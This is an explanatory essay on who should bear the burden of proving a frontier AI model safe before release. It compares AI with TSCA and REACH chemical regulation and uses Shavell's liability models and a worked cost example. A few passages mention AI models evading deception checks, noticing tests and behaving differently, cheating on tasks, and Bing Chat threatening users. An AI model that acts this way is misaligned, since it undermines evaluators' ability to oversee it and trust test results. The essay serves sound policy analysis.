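# Who should bear the burden of proving an AI model safe before release

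## What it means to bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence and to convince the decision-maker. The party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Courts gave the phrase its technical meaning, but the same problem arises in laws on dangerous products, and legislators now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). Some want a company to show that a powerful AI model is safe before releasing it. Others would allow release until the state can show danger or harm. Chemical law has tried versions of both approaches for decades. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) long left most of the burden with the regulator, while the European Union's REACH regulation makes industry supply the safety data.

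Suppose a developer has finished a model. Its staff ran the tests they had time for and found nothing alarming, but nobody knows how much the model would help an amateur build a weapon, or how well its safeguards would hold once millions of people had tried to get around them. Several more months of testing might or might not settle the matter. Delaying release would lose the developer sales and may deprive the public of a harmless and useful product, while releasing the model would expose the public to a risk that nobody has measured. A rule about the burden of proof determines which of these losses to accept while the evidence is incomplete, and it also affects who has a reason to gather the rest.

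### Production, persuasion, standard and default

"Burden of proof" covers at least four questions: who has to produce the data, who has to convince whom, how strong the proof must be, and what happens to the product if nobody proves anything. A law can settle each question separately, so a politician's promise to "shift the burden" is vague unless it specifies which of them would change.

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the burden of production, which determines who must come forward with evidence at a given point, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The two burdens can fall on different parties. A law can also name one party as responsible but in practice leave the work to another. The original text of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) declared that manufacturers should be responsible for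 developing data on their chemicals. But the notice they had to file before making a new chemical called only for information they already had, as the law professor John Applegate points out in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* (2008). If the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the act, wanted more information, it had to prove that it needed it.

The standard of proof determines how strong the proof must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually ask only which side's account is more likely. Product laws use other standards. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011), which defends putting the burden on companies, mentions several that a legislature might choose: that the product poses no substantial risk to health, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that it meets safety standards fixed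 in advance. The choice matters because a model with a known and serious danger could pass a risk-benefit test if it were useful enough, but would fail a "no substantial risk" test however useful it was.

That leaves the default outcome, which is what happens to the product if nobody proves anything or a deadline passes without a decision. It usually follows from the burden of persuasion, which may be why people tend to overlook it, but a deadline can let a developer release a model without having met that burden. Suppose a law gives a regulator 60 days to review each new model, and the developer must supply test results and convince the regulator that the risk is acceptable. One developer files results from 40 of the 50 tests the regulator asked for. Those results look fine, but on day 60 the regulator still cannot say whether the model is safe enough. The model goes on sale if the law allows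 release unless the regulator has objected by then, and stays off the market if the law requires approval first. The evidence, the standard and the party that has to do the convincing are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on which default the law sets.

Moving the burden of persuasion can have the same effect, and *Schaffer* contains a real instance. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities in Maryland disputed the plan that his school district had drawn up for him. An administrative judge heard the case for three days, thought the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden belonged to the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the party seeking relief, which in this case meant the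 parents.)

The Court remarked that the evidence will be evenly balanced in very few cases. That is a fair point about schools and civil standards, but it applies poorly to AI, because the stricter the required proof, the more often the burden alone decides the outcome. Let *p* be the regulator's probability that a model is acceptably safe. If the developer has to prove safety to a level *s*, the model can be released only when *p* is above *s*. If the state has to prove danger to a level *t*, it can block the model only when *p* is below 1 − *t*. The two rules disagree for every value of *p* from 1 − *t* to *s*. With both levels at 50 percent, they disagree only when *p* is exactly 50 percent. With both at 90 percent, they disagree whenever *p* is between 10 and 90 percent, and a model that nobody understands very well will probably fall in that range. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*,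 an economic analysis of court rules, acknowledges that the line between assigning a burden and setting a required level of confidence is blurry.

The default can also be a partial restriction. Sachs describes his principle as a default "hold" on activities that may pose serious risks, but he also allows milder defaults, such as limits on use or compulsory warnings. For an AI model, the equivalent might be release to a few hundred vetted customers until better evidence is available.

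### Why "prove it is safe" does not mean a mathematical proof

One objection to requiring proof of safety is that it would amount to banning AI development. The objection came up on LessWrong, an internet forum where many people who work on AI safety write. *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023) argued there that companies should prove their models safe, and that nobody should expect outside auditors to prove them dangerous. One commenter answered that anyone who wants to ban AI development should say so. Akash replied that a duty to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban, but the commenter did not accept this. The argument in the thread was that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a regulator that enforced the rule as written would stop all development. A regulator that enforced it loosely might end up collecting six-thousand-page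 filings that only companies with compliance departments could write, or might ask for proof of something narrow that has little bearing on safety, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

Another commenter in the same discussion agreed with Akash's norm but proposed calling it a "burden of evidence", because "proof" would rarely be the right word for what companies would provide. The commenter expected that in practice a company would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and had found no problems.

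The objection that the burden of proof amounts to a ban is a good argument against a standard like "beyond a reasonable doubt," which may well be out of reach for a powerful model. It is a much weaker argument against putting the burden on developers, because a legislature can require the developer to do the convincing and still choose a standard that a careful company could meet. Serious proposals do this. Sachs rejects the versions of his principle that would halt every risky activity until someone proves it safe, and TSCA's standard is "unreasonable" risk, which allows some risk to remain. Changing the wording does not remove the worry about thick files and narrow tests, though, because a developer can meet a burden of evidence with evidence of the wrong thing.

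Another point from the thread is that checking a finished model for deception might be harder than training one that does not deceive, since a capable model may be trying to avoid detection. If a law accepted only tests of behaviour, developers could meet it without ever dealing with deception. One reply suggested that regulators should be flexible about evidence and accept arguments based on how the developer trained the model. That seems sensible, but regulators would then have to judge those arguments as well as count test results.

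### TSCA and REACH

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial and commercial chemicals in the United States, but not food, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. EPA's *Summary of the Toxic Substances Control Act* puts the inventory of chemicals in commerce at more than 83,000, many of which reached the market with little safety data. The burden for chemicals on that inventory lies largely with EPA, which must find an "unreasonable risk" before it can restrict one. For a new chemical, a company must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts production. Until 2016, EPA could choose whether to review the notice, and if it raised no objection in time, the chemical could go to market (Yen and Bowers, 2021). Congress changed the law that year, and EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before production can begin, which EPA (2016) said altered "the fundamental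 nature" of its review. The duty to produce data changed much less. EPA can order companies to run new tests, but it generally has to justify the need for them first.

The act may change again. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Aidala (2026) wrote after the November elections, in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, that the outgoing Congress might still renew the act's fee provisions but would probably leave its substance unchanged.

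REACH, short for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, is the EU's counterpart. The EU adopted it at the end of 2006 to replace more than forty directives and regulations, and it took effect in 2007. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company that wants to make or import a substance in large amounts must send a registration dossier, a file of data on the substance's hazards and uses, to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which checks it. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post that explores the comparison with AI, says that the private sector carries the burden of collecting the data and demonstrating safety. Applegate reads REACH as a deliberate reversal of many of the choices Congress made in TSCA, but he thinks people exaggerate the contrast, because REACH kept much of the older law's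 approach, including its attention to degrees of risk and to cost.

### Frontier models, evaluations and safety cases

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model no longer qualifies once several better ones exist. A model is also less stable than a chemical, which makes it harder to regulate. TSCA defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", and benzene will be the same molecule in ten years. But a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards after the regulator has seen it, and it is not obvious when the result counts as a new product.

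An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what users can make it do despite its safeguards. A tester might ask a model to find a security hole in software, count how often it cheats on a task when given the chance, or pay experts to try to persuade it to comply with dangerous requests. These tests measure different things, and a model that never misbehaves on its own may still do so when a determined user pushes it to.

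A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Evaluations can supply some of the evidence, but the developer must also argue that good results, together with the model's safeguards and monitoring, make it safe enough for the planned release. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, observes that the burden of proof already lies with the developer or manufacturer in high-risk industries with mature risk management, and argues that standards for advanced AI should draw on the best of that practice.

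### Between licensing and liability

Under pre-release proof, the developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. The fullest form is licensing, which US law applies to prescription drugs and pesticides. The maker submits its evidence and cannot sell the product without approval. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the developer can release a product without first proving it safe, and the state or the victims act later through orders, fines or lawsuits. Applegate notes that the main weakness of lawsuits as a form of prevention is that a company will avoid a harm only as far as avoiding it costs less than paying for it. If victims cannot show what injured them, the company may never pay.

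Most actual rules fall somewhere between. Conditional release is close to licensing. The product may be released with limits on who uses it or how, while the maker gathers more evidence. TSCA now works partly in this way. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) provides for five possible determinations on a new chemical, each with a required action, and some can lead to an order that permits production only within set limits. Under a notification rule, which is less demanding, the developer tells the regulator what it is about to release and may release it after a fixed time unless the regulator acts. TSCA's rule for new chemicals worked roughly this way before 2016. Under self-certification, the developer runs its own tests and declares that it has met a standard. It needs no one's approval before release, but it may be penalized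 later for a false declaration.

People disagree about where on this range AI belongs, partly because they disagree about who would end up with power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. Some commenters who sided with Akash also had doubts about copying drug licensing, because the US Food and Drug Administration has at times kept out comparatively safe and highly effective medicines. Sachs would put the burden on companies only in settings such as chemicals, where exposure is widespread and uncertainty is deep. He thinks liability and informed consent often suit separate risks that affect relatively few people.

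All of these rules, as usually described, take effect at or around release, and for AI that may be too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, which evaluates frontier models, argues that a company's internal use of a powerful model could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing it could, since someone might steal it. A chemical company that has made a few grams of a new compound in a laboratory has exposed few people to it, but a developer with a finished model on its servers may already be running thousands of copies. A law that demanded strict proof before sale, but nothing earlier, would leave safety during this period to the company's own judgement.

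## Theory: when proof should come before release

The argument for letting companies release first and pay for any harm later is that having to pay gives them a reason to avoid causing it. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argued that whether to rely on this incentive or have the state set safety requirements in advance depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

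### Shavell's four conditions

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because the person creating a risk knows more about it than an agency does. If I cut down a tree in my garden, no government agency knows how likely it is to hit my neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to leave the precautions to me and charge me for any damage. But many health and environmental risks need epidemiologists or ecologists to assess them, and an agency may understand those risks better than the firm does.

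Ability to pay matters because a firm can't lose more than it owns. A firm with $10 million has no more reason to prevent a billion-dollar disaster than to prevent a $10 million one. Shavell notes that even a large firm can do more harm than it could pay for, and mentions nuclear accidents and asbestos.

A firm may also never be sued. The harm may take decades to appear, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing. Its cause may also be impossible to trace, as when nobody can tell whether a patient's lung cancer came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes.

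Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to check everyone. A later paper, Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts should therefore examine a firm's behaviour in more detail than regulators do.

Shavell concluded that the state should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. That covers most concerns about chemicals. For AI, the conditions support different conclusions. The developer usually knows far more about its model than any agency, although a government weapons laboratory may know more about whether the model's answers would help someone build a weapon. A rich developer could pay for a lot of harm, but not for a catastrophe, and a small group that modifies a downloaded model could pay for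 almost nothing. Victims of a fraud or a cyberattack may never learn that the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the argument, apart from administrative costs, into mathematical form. A firm spends *x* on care. More care lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

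*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

But a firm that faces only lawsuits minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. If *q* is less than 1, or *y* is less than *h*, the firm takes too little care. The regulator in the model has a different problem. It can make every firm take care, however poor the firm is, but it can't tell the dangerous firms from the relatively harmless ones. It therefore sets a single standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

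Whether liability or a safety standard works better can depend on firms' assets and their chance of being sued. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability works better than the best single standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and it still works better at $70,000 and 65 percent. At $60,000 and 50 percent, the standard works better. Shavell stresses that using both is often best, because the regulator can then set a lower standard and rely on liability to make the more dangerous firms exceed it. Adding liability lowers the best required spending on care from $86.12 to $70 in the $80,000 case, but doesn't lower it in the $60,000 case because liability is too weak there to have any effect.

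An extension of the model covers risks that the regulator understands and the firms do not. Liability influences a firm through what it expects to pay, so a developer that believes its AI model is harmless will not spend much to avoid lawsuits. The same would be true of a chemical company that did not know about a particular way chemicals can damage the liver.

Shavell's regulator sets a standard of care, which is not quite the same as making each firm prove that its product is safe. In his model, the regulator does badly only when it can't see how dangerous each firm is, and putting the burden of proof on firms is partly a way to get that information. A developer with an unusually safe AI model could demonstrate this and avoid precautions designed for the average one, provided that the developer reports honestly and the tests are informative.

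### A worked example

The following example has the same structure as Shavell's model, with the costs of pre-release proof added. All its numbers are illustrative.

A developer is about to release a model that has a 3 percent chance of causing a $50 billion accident. Safety work costing $100 million would reduce the chance to 2 percent. The developer has $10 billion in assets, and there is a 50 percent chance that a court would hold it liable for an accident. If liability is its only incentive, the developer skips the work, because the expected saving is 1 percent × 50 percent × $10 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the work costs. But the expected saving to society is 1 percent × $50 billion, or $500 million, so skipping the work wastes $400 million after subtracting its cost.

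Now suppose the developer has to do the safety work and prove its model safe before release. Testing and paperwork cost another $50 million. The review takes three months, and each month of delay costs the developer and its users a combined $40 million. The regulator also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly holding back a safe model worth $2 billion, which adds an expected $100 million. These costs total $270 million. Pre-release proof is still worthwhile because it recovers the $400 million, for a net gain of $130 million. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

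| Change to the example | Does the developer do the safety work under liability alone? | Gain from pre-release proof over liability alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | +$130 million |
| Assets of $30 billion, not $10 billion | Yes | −$270 million |
| 90% chance of being held liable, not 50% | No | +$130 million |
| Harm of $30 billion, not $50 billion | No | −$70 million |
| Safety work cuts the risk by half a percentage point, not one | No | −$120 million |
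| Delay of nine months, not three | No | −$110 million |
| 15% chance of wrongly holding back a safe model, not 5% | No | −$70 million |

Once the developer's assets pass $20 billion, review before release is no longer worthwhile, because the developer would do the safety work anyway and the review would only add cost. Compulsory insurance might have the same effect if insurers were willing to sell that much cover. Making lawsuits easier to win would not help much in this example. Even if the developer were certain to lose everything it owned after an accident, the safety work would save it only $100 million, which is exactly what the work costs. For a startup with $20 million in assets, liability would provide an incentive of only $100,000.

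Requiring proof before release stops being worthwhile if it delays release by more than a little over six months. But that threshold depends heavily on how bad the accident could be. If the accident would cost $500 billion, proof would be worth a delay of nearly ten years at the same monthly cost. People who agree about everything else in the example could still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the worst case, and they have very little data to settle that disagreement.

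The example also assumes that the review makes the developer do useful safety work. If the required tests measured the wrong thing and the work achieved less than about three-quarters of the intended reduction in risk, the rule would cost more than it saved. But the example also leaves out any benefit from stopping a model that turns out to be too dangerous to release. It also ignores mistakes by courts, which can discourage a careful firm from entering the market.

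### Why a firm may prefer not to know

The example treats the chance of being held liable as fixed, but a developer can change it by deciding what to investigate. Suppose the 50 percent chance depends on the victims' lawyers obtaining an internal report that describes the danger, and that without such a report the chance would be 20 percent. With a 3 percent chance of an accident and $10 billion at stake, writing the report raises the developer's expected liability from $60 million to $150 million. If fixing the problem would cost the developer more than it saves, the cheapest option is not to investigate.

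Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law has encouraged this behaviour for decades. Most of the laws do not require firms to study the harm they may be doing, and a firm that does so anyway is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. Because regulators also need information before they can act, a firm has good reason to stay ignorant. When the stakes are high, it may also spend money to discredit research by others. Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, compares the result to a common pasture where nobody knows whether there are 12 cows or 120, and the owners insist that the cows are fertilising the grass.

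If proof of safety is required before release, a developer that has run no tests can't release its model, so it loses the whole value of the product instead of gaining a legal defence. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for putting the burden on developers, because the regulator doesn't need to know anything about the danger beforehand.

A firm might still test its product and hide the bad results. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS, the synthetic compounds now known as "forever chemicals", seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. According to Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals went into raincoats, food packaging and eventually the water supply. A duty to produce evidence therefore needs penalties for hiding it, which Wagner also recommends. Wagner observes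 that serious ignorance about pesticides and food additives persists despite elaborate licensing requirements, so licensing does not guarantee that risks will be understood.

The law could also hold companies liable for their ignorance after release. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes liability rules that would require companies to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, building on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy." Such rules would weaken the case for pre-release proof where harm develops slowly enough for a court to order the research in time. They would weaken that case less for a model that could cause a disaster in its first month.

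### What approval regulation needs

Requiring evidence helps only if someone can judge it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what this takes, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its main example. It uses "approval regulation" to mean licensing based on compulsory tests. The tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. The FDA can insist on proper trials because it can refuse the drug, and firms test more because the agency probably asks for stronger evidence than they would ask of themselves. A firm with other drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will need the agency's approval again.

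Carpenter and Ezell list the features of the drug industry that make this system workable, though they take no position on whether it is the best one for drugs. A molecule is easy to identify. The agency knows which firms are developing drugs and when they run trials. Doctors know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and trials usually include enough patients to estimate how often they happen. Secretly selling an unapproved drug is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products.

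Frontier AI is a poor fit for approval before release. Developers keep modifying their models, so a regulator would struggle to decide which versions need a new approval. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly. Developers also have reasons to withhold test results, and a developer in a country with lax rules could ignore the system.

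Testing is a further difficulty. Drug regulators can usually put a probability on a known side effect. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, people may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, or may fail to imagine it at all. They compare red teaming to financial institutions' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A developer could pass every test and still release a model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

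This is a good argument against copying drug law, but a weaker one for relying on lawsuits. A court would also struggle to decide who was responsible for a modified model, and it would have no power over a developer abroad that ignored it. If nobody can estimate a risk before release, nobody can say how much a careful developer should have spent to prevent it. The two approaches differ more in who suffers from this ignorance, which delays the developer under approval regulation and exposes the public to the risk under liability.

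Some of the obstacles may also be temporary. Carpenter and Ezell say that their analysis is not an impossibility result. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might notice, and if the cost keeps the number of developers small, a regulator can watch them all. But the regulator would need staff to do this, and nothing in AI compares to the more than 60,000 bank examiners that US agencies employed in 2022. Even the FDA has trouble getting firms to act once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. Firms had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

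Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learn from them. US drug law developed this way. A 1906 act let the government inspect and remove drugs after they had gone on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and proof that drugs worked became compulsory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning has a serious flaw if the first bad accident is hard to recover from.

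### When companies compete on the tests

Approval also depends on tests staying informative after developers know that a lot of money depends on the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem with six model developers, an organisation that tests their models, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 simulated months, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, while customers switch between developers and funders reward high scores. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

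The researchers compared what happened when the testing organisation's benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, were fully public, a mixture of public and private, mostly private or entirely private. The private benchmarks also weighted each skill somewhat differently from the public ones. A fifth arrangement, the control, kept the public weights and changed only how the results came out. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched.

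Moving from entirely public to entirely private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models and on 9 of 13 in the runs with fixed rules. But in all ten runs with language models, it widened the gap on tests of instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical test was supposed to measure mainly medical knowledge. The private version gave more weight to general reasoning, which developers had already improved because other benchmarks rewarded it, so their scores rose although their models were no better for medical users. The gap did not widen consistently in the control, which suggests that the change in weights was responsible.

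A much smaller experiment let developers pay the testing organisation for extra attempts and early access to new benchmarks. The gap between scores and satisfaction grew slightly in both runs with language models. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose on average in 30 runs with fixed rules, so the experiment provides little evidence of how paid evaluation affects competition.

None of this compares pre-release proof with liability. All the reported runs used the same settings for the regulator, the model had no agency that could refuse a release, and customer satisfaction differs from safety. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses and say it is unclear how the mechanism would work under FDA-style gatekeeping. A narrow but useful warning for regulators is that a test with secret questions is harder to game but may still measure the wrong ability.

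### Chemicals and AI models compared

The two kinds of product differ in ways that affect each part of the argument. In the table, a model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

| | Industrial chemicals | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of products | More than 83,000 on the US inventory | Few at any one time, but many modified versions |
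| Stability after release | The molecule stays the same | Retraining, new tools or weaker safeguards can change the risk |
| Speed of harm | Sometimes immediate, often years or decades | Potentially hours for an attack, years for cumulative harms |
| Recall | Sales can stop, but persistent chemicals remain in water and bodies | The developer can switch off a model it hosts; nobody can recall downloaded weights |
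| Reaction to the test | None | The model may notice the test and behave differently |
| Cost of delay | Lost sales, sometimes a longer wait for a safer substitute | Lost sales and use; rivals may overtake the model within months |

There are few frontier models, so reviewing each one before release is easier than it would be for chemicals. But each approval is less useful, because the approved version may soon change. Delay also probably takes up more of the useful life of an AI model than of a chemical, and the developer's proof is weaker if the model can react to a test.

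I give most weight to whether a developer can withdraw a model after release. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it within minutes, waiting for evidence of harm is a reasonable policy for many risks, as long as somebody is looking for that evidence. Once a developer releases the weights, it can never withdraw them. A law could therefore require stronger proof before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model through its own servers. Even for a hosted model, withdrawal comes too late if the harm is both fast and severe.

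Bogen's comparison with PFAS is mainly about slower harms. An automated hiring system that always ranks certain people a little lower may damage their careers without ever openly rejecting them. Many people face a somewhat higher risk, and afterwards nobody can say exactly whom the system harmed. Shavell expected lawsuits to fail under these conditions. Proving safety before release is also difficult, because a few months of testing would probably miss an effect that takes years to build up. The comparison supports continued monitoring at least as much as it supports requiring proof before release.

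Bogen also describes how AI models differ from chemicals. The set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying. Restricting a system that produces text can restrict speech, which is not a problem with industrial solvents. PFAS harmed people without anyone intending it, whereas many of the worst fears about AI involve a person who wants to do harm. A model can become more dangerous when such a person tries to get around its safeguards, while a chemical's toxicity stays the same.

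For questions of proof, the most useful part of the essay is about how agencies judge risk. In the 1970s and early 1980s, US agencies produced very different estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions to fill gaps in the data. For example, they had to infer the risk to people exposed to tiny doses from tests that gave rats high ones. In 1983 a National Research Council report, which became known as the Red Book, told agencies to separate risk assessment, which means estimating how large the harm is and how confident anyone can be about it, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. Bogen thinks that mixing the two lets officials adjust the science to suit a policy, or present a policy choice as a scientific finding.

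Her recent example is low-dose radiation. US regulators have long assumed that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits instead. Bogen says the order cited no supporting evidence. Whoever chooses the assumption can largely determine the conclusion, even if the formal burden of proof does not move.

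Something similar could happen with an AI model if its developer chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided how much risk was acceptable. The developer would nominally carry the burden of proof, but it would also decide whether it had met that burden. Under the Red Book's approach, evaluators would report what they found and how unsure they were, and an official who answers to the public would decide whether that was good enough. The decision would still be political. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained at the time that risk assessment could become a permanent excuse for delay, and Bogen accepts that the Red Book made disagreements clearer without ending them. But the official would at least have to say openly that, for instance, a 1 percent chance of a serious accident was acceptable.

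### How much evidence a rule needs

Besides deciding how much a developer should have to prove, legislators must decide how much they themselves need to know before imposing any rule. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the law should change only when people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

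Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, and that inaction keeps the evidence scarce. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the flight that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers disregard the warnings. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades arguing that more research was needed before anyone acted.

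They are right that companies are partly responsible for the lack of evidence. The historical comparison is less convincing. It shows that people with something to sell have asked for more evidence in bad faith, but the same request can be reasonable, even from people with something to sell. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group.

The best reply is that weak evidence produces bad rules as well as missing ones. A legislature that guesses wrong may make developers test for an unimportant danger while they neglect a serious one, and the public may feel safer than it is. The 1958 Delaney Clause, which Bogen describes, barred US approval of any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. When the FDA used it against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the rats in the studies had received unrealistic amounts.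 Public health advocates answered that better measurement was revealing harms that had always been there. But the law did not let the agency consider whether a tiny dose mattered. Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that being able to imagine AI ending the world does not justify the most restrictive rule available.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, 2024) asks for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues quote the article and complain that it did not disclose the industry ties of five of its authors. They want governments first to help people identify and study the risks, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Someone could accept both positions, because a duty to run tests and publish the results is a much smaller commitment than a duty to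 convince a regulator before release. Testing and publishing is fairly cheap, and a legislature can repeal the requirement if the tests prove useless.

In the worked example, testing accounted for only $50 million of the $270 million cost of pre-release proof. The rest came from delay and from the chance of holding back a safe model. When evidence is weak, a legislature could reasonably require testing now and wait for better evidence before adding the veto. But waiting is safe only if the harm can be undone. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights while the tests are still running, the weights can't be recalled when better evidence arrives the next year.

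## Surveys of chemicals sold without safety data

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market. EPA listed them in its inventory, and companies kept selling them. The act allowed EPA to review existing chemicals but did not require it to. By 2005 the agency had reviewed an estimated 2 percent of those chemicals, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

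The exemption was practical, because no agency could have judged 62,000 files at once, and banning every chemical that lacked a file would have shut down much of the economy. But EPA still needed a way to find out which of the old chemicals were dangerous. Section 4 of the act was supposed to provide one by allowing the agency to make companies test their products.

### The testing trap

To require a test under the original section 4, EPA had to write a rule and find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and people or the environment were or might be substantially exposed to it.

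Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) explain in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* that the finding about risk often required the information EPA was trying to obtain. EPA officials told GAO that the alternative, a finding about exposure, was also hard to make. To assess exposure fully, they needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, whether they breathed it in or absorbed it through the skin, and how much they took in over what period. EPA had to estimate most of this because it could not send monitoring equipment to every workplace and home. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997), a report for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), called section 4 a Catch-22 that EPA had to get through separately for each chemical, and even for each test.

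EPA took between two and ten years to finish a test rule, and by 2005 it had issued rules for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals then on the inventory. Officials had said in 1994 that issuing a rule cost between about $68,500 and $234,000, so money was probably not the main obstacle.

Industry representatives told GAO that EPA already had the power it needed, because section 8 of the act let it demand studies that companies already held and use them to decide whether to require new tests. EPA officials replied that writing one rule to collect old studies and another to order new ones was slow and inefficient. The act required companies to report immediately any evidence that their chemicals posed a substantial risk, but they generally had no standing duty to submit results showing that a chemical was harmless. So if EPA had heard nothing about a chemical, its maker might have tested it and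 found nothing wrong, or nobody might have tested it.

EPA tried to get around the problem by negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies, but a federal court ruled in 1984 that these could not replace the rules Congress had prescribed. From 1986 it used enforceable consent agreements, which did not require it to make findings about risk and exposure. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, but they needed willing companies and had covered only about 60 chemicals by 2005. EPA formally decided not to require tests for another 250 chemicals. In several cases this was because companies or other organisations had supplied the data after EPA started proceedings, so the threat of a rule evidently had some effect even though EPA rarely issued one.

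An AI law could easily contain the same trap. If an agency could demand evaluations only after finding that a particular model might be dangerous, it would often need the results of those evaluations to justify demanding them.

### Four attempts to count the missing data

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published the first large survey in 1984. According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, the council's committees drew a random sample of 675 substances from lists of drugs, pesticides, food additives, cosmetic ingredients and industrial chemicals. They then randomly picked 100 of those that had at least minimal toxicity data and compiled a dossier on each. According to the methods chapter, *Data Evaluation*, the committees decided which tests each substance needed based on how people used it or came into contact with it, then judged whether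 anyone had done those tests well enough.

Roe and colleagues tried to update the survey in 1997, using a less demanding definition of adequate data. They took the definition from a set of screening tests that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed on in 1990. In 1998, EPA studied chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. GAO later reported EPA's estimate of how many premanufacture notices came with test results.

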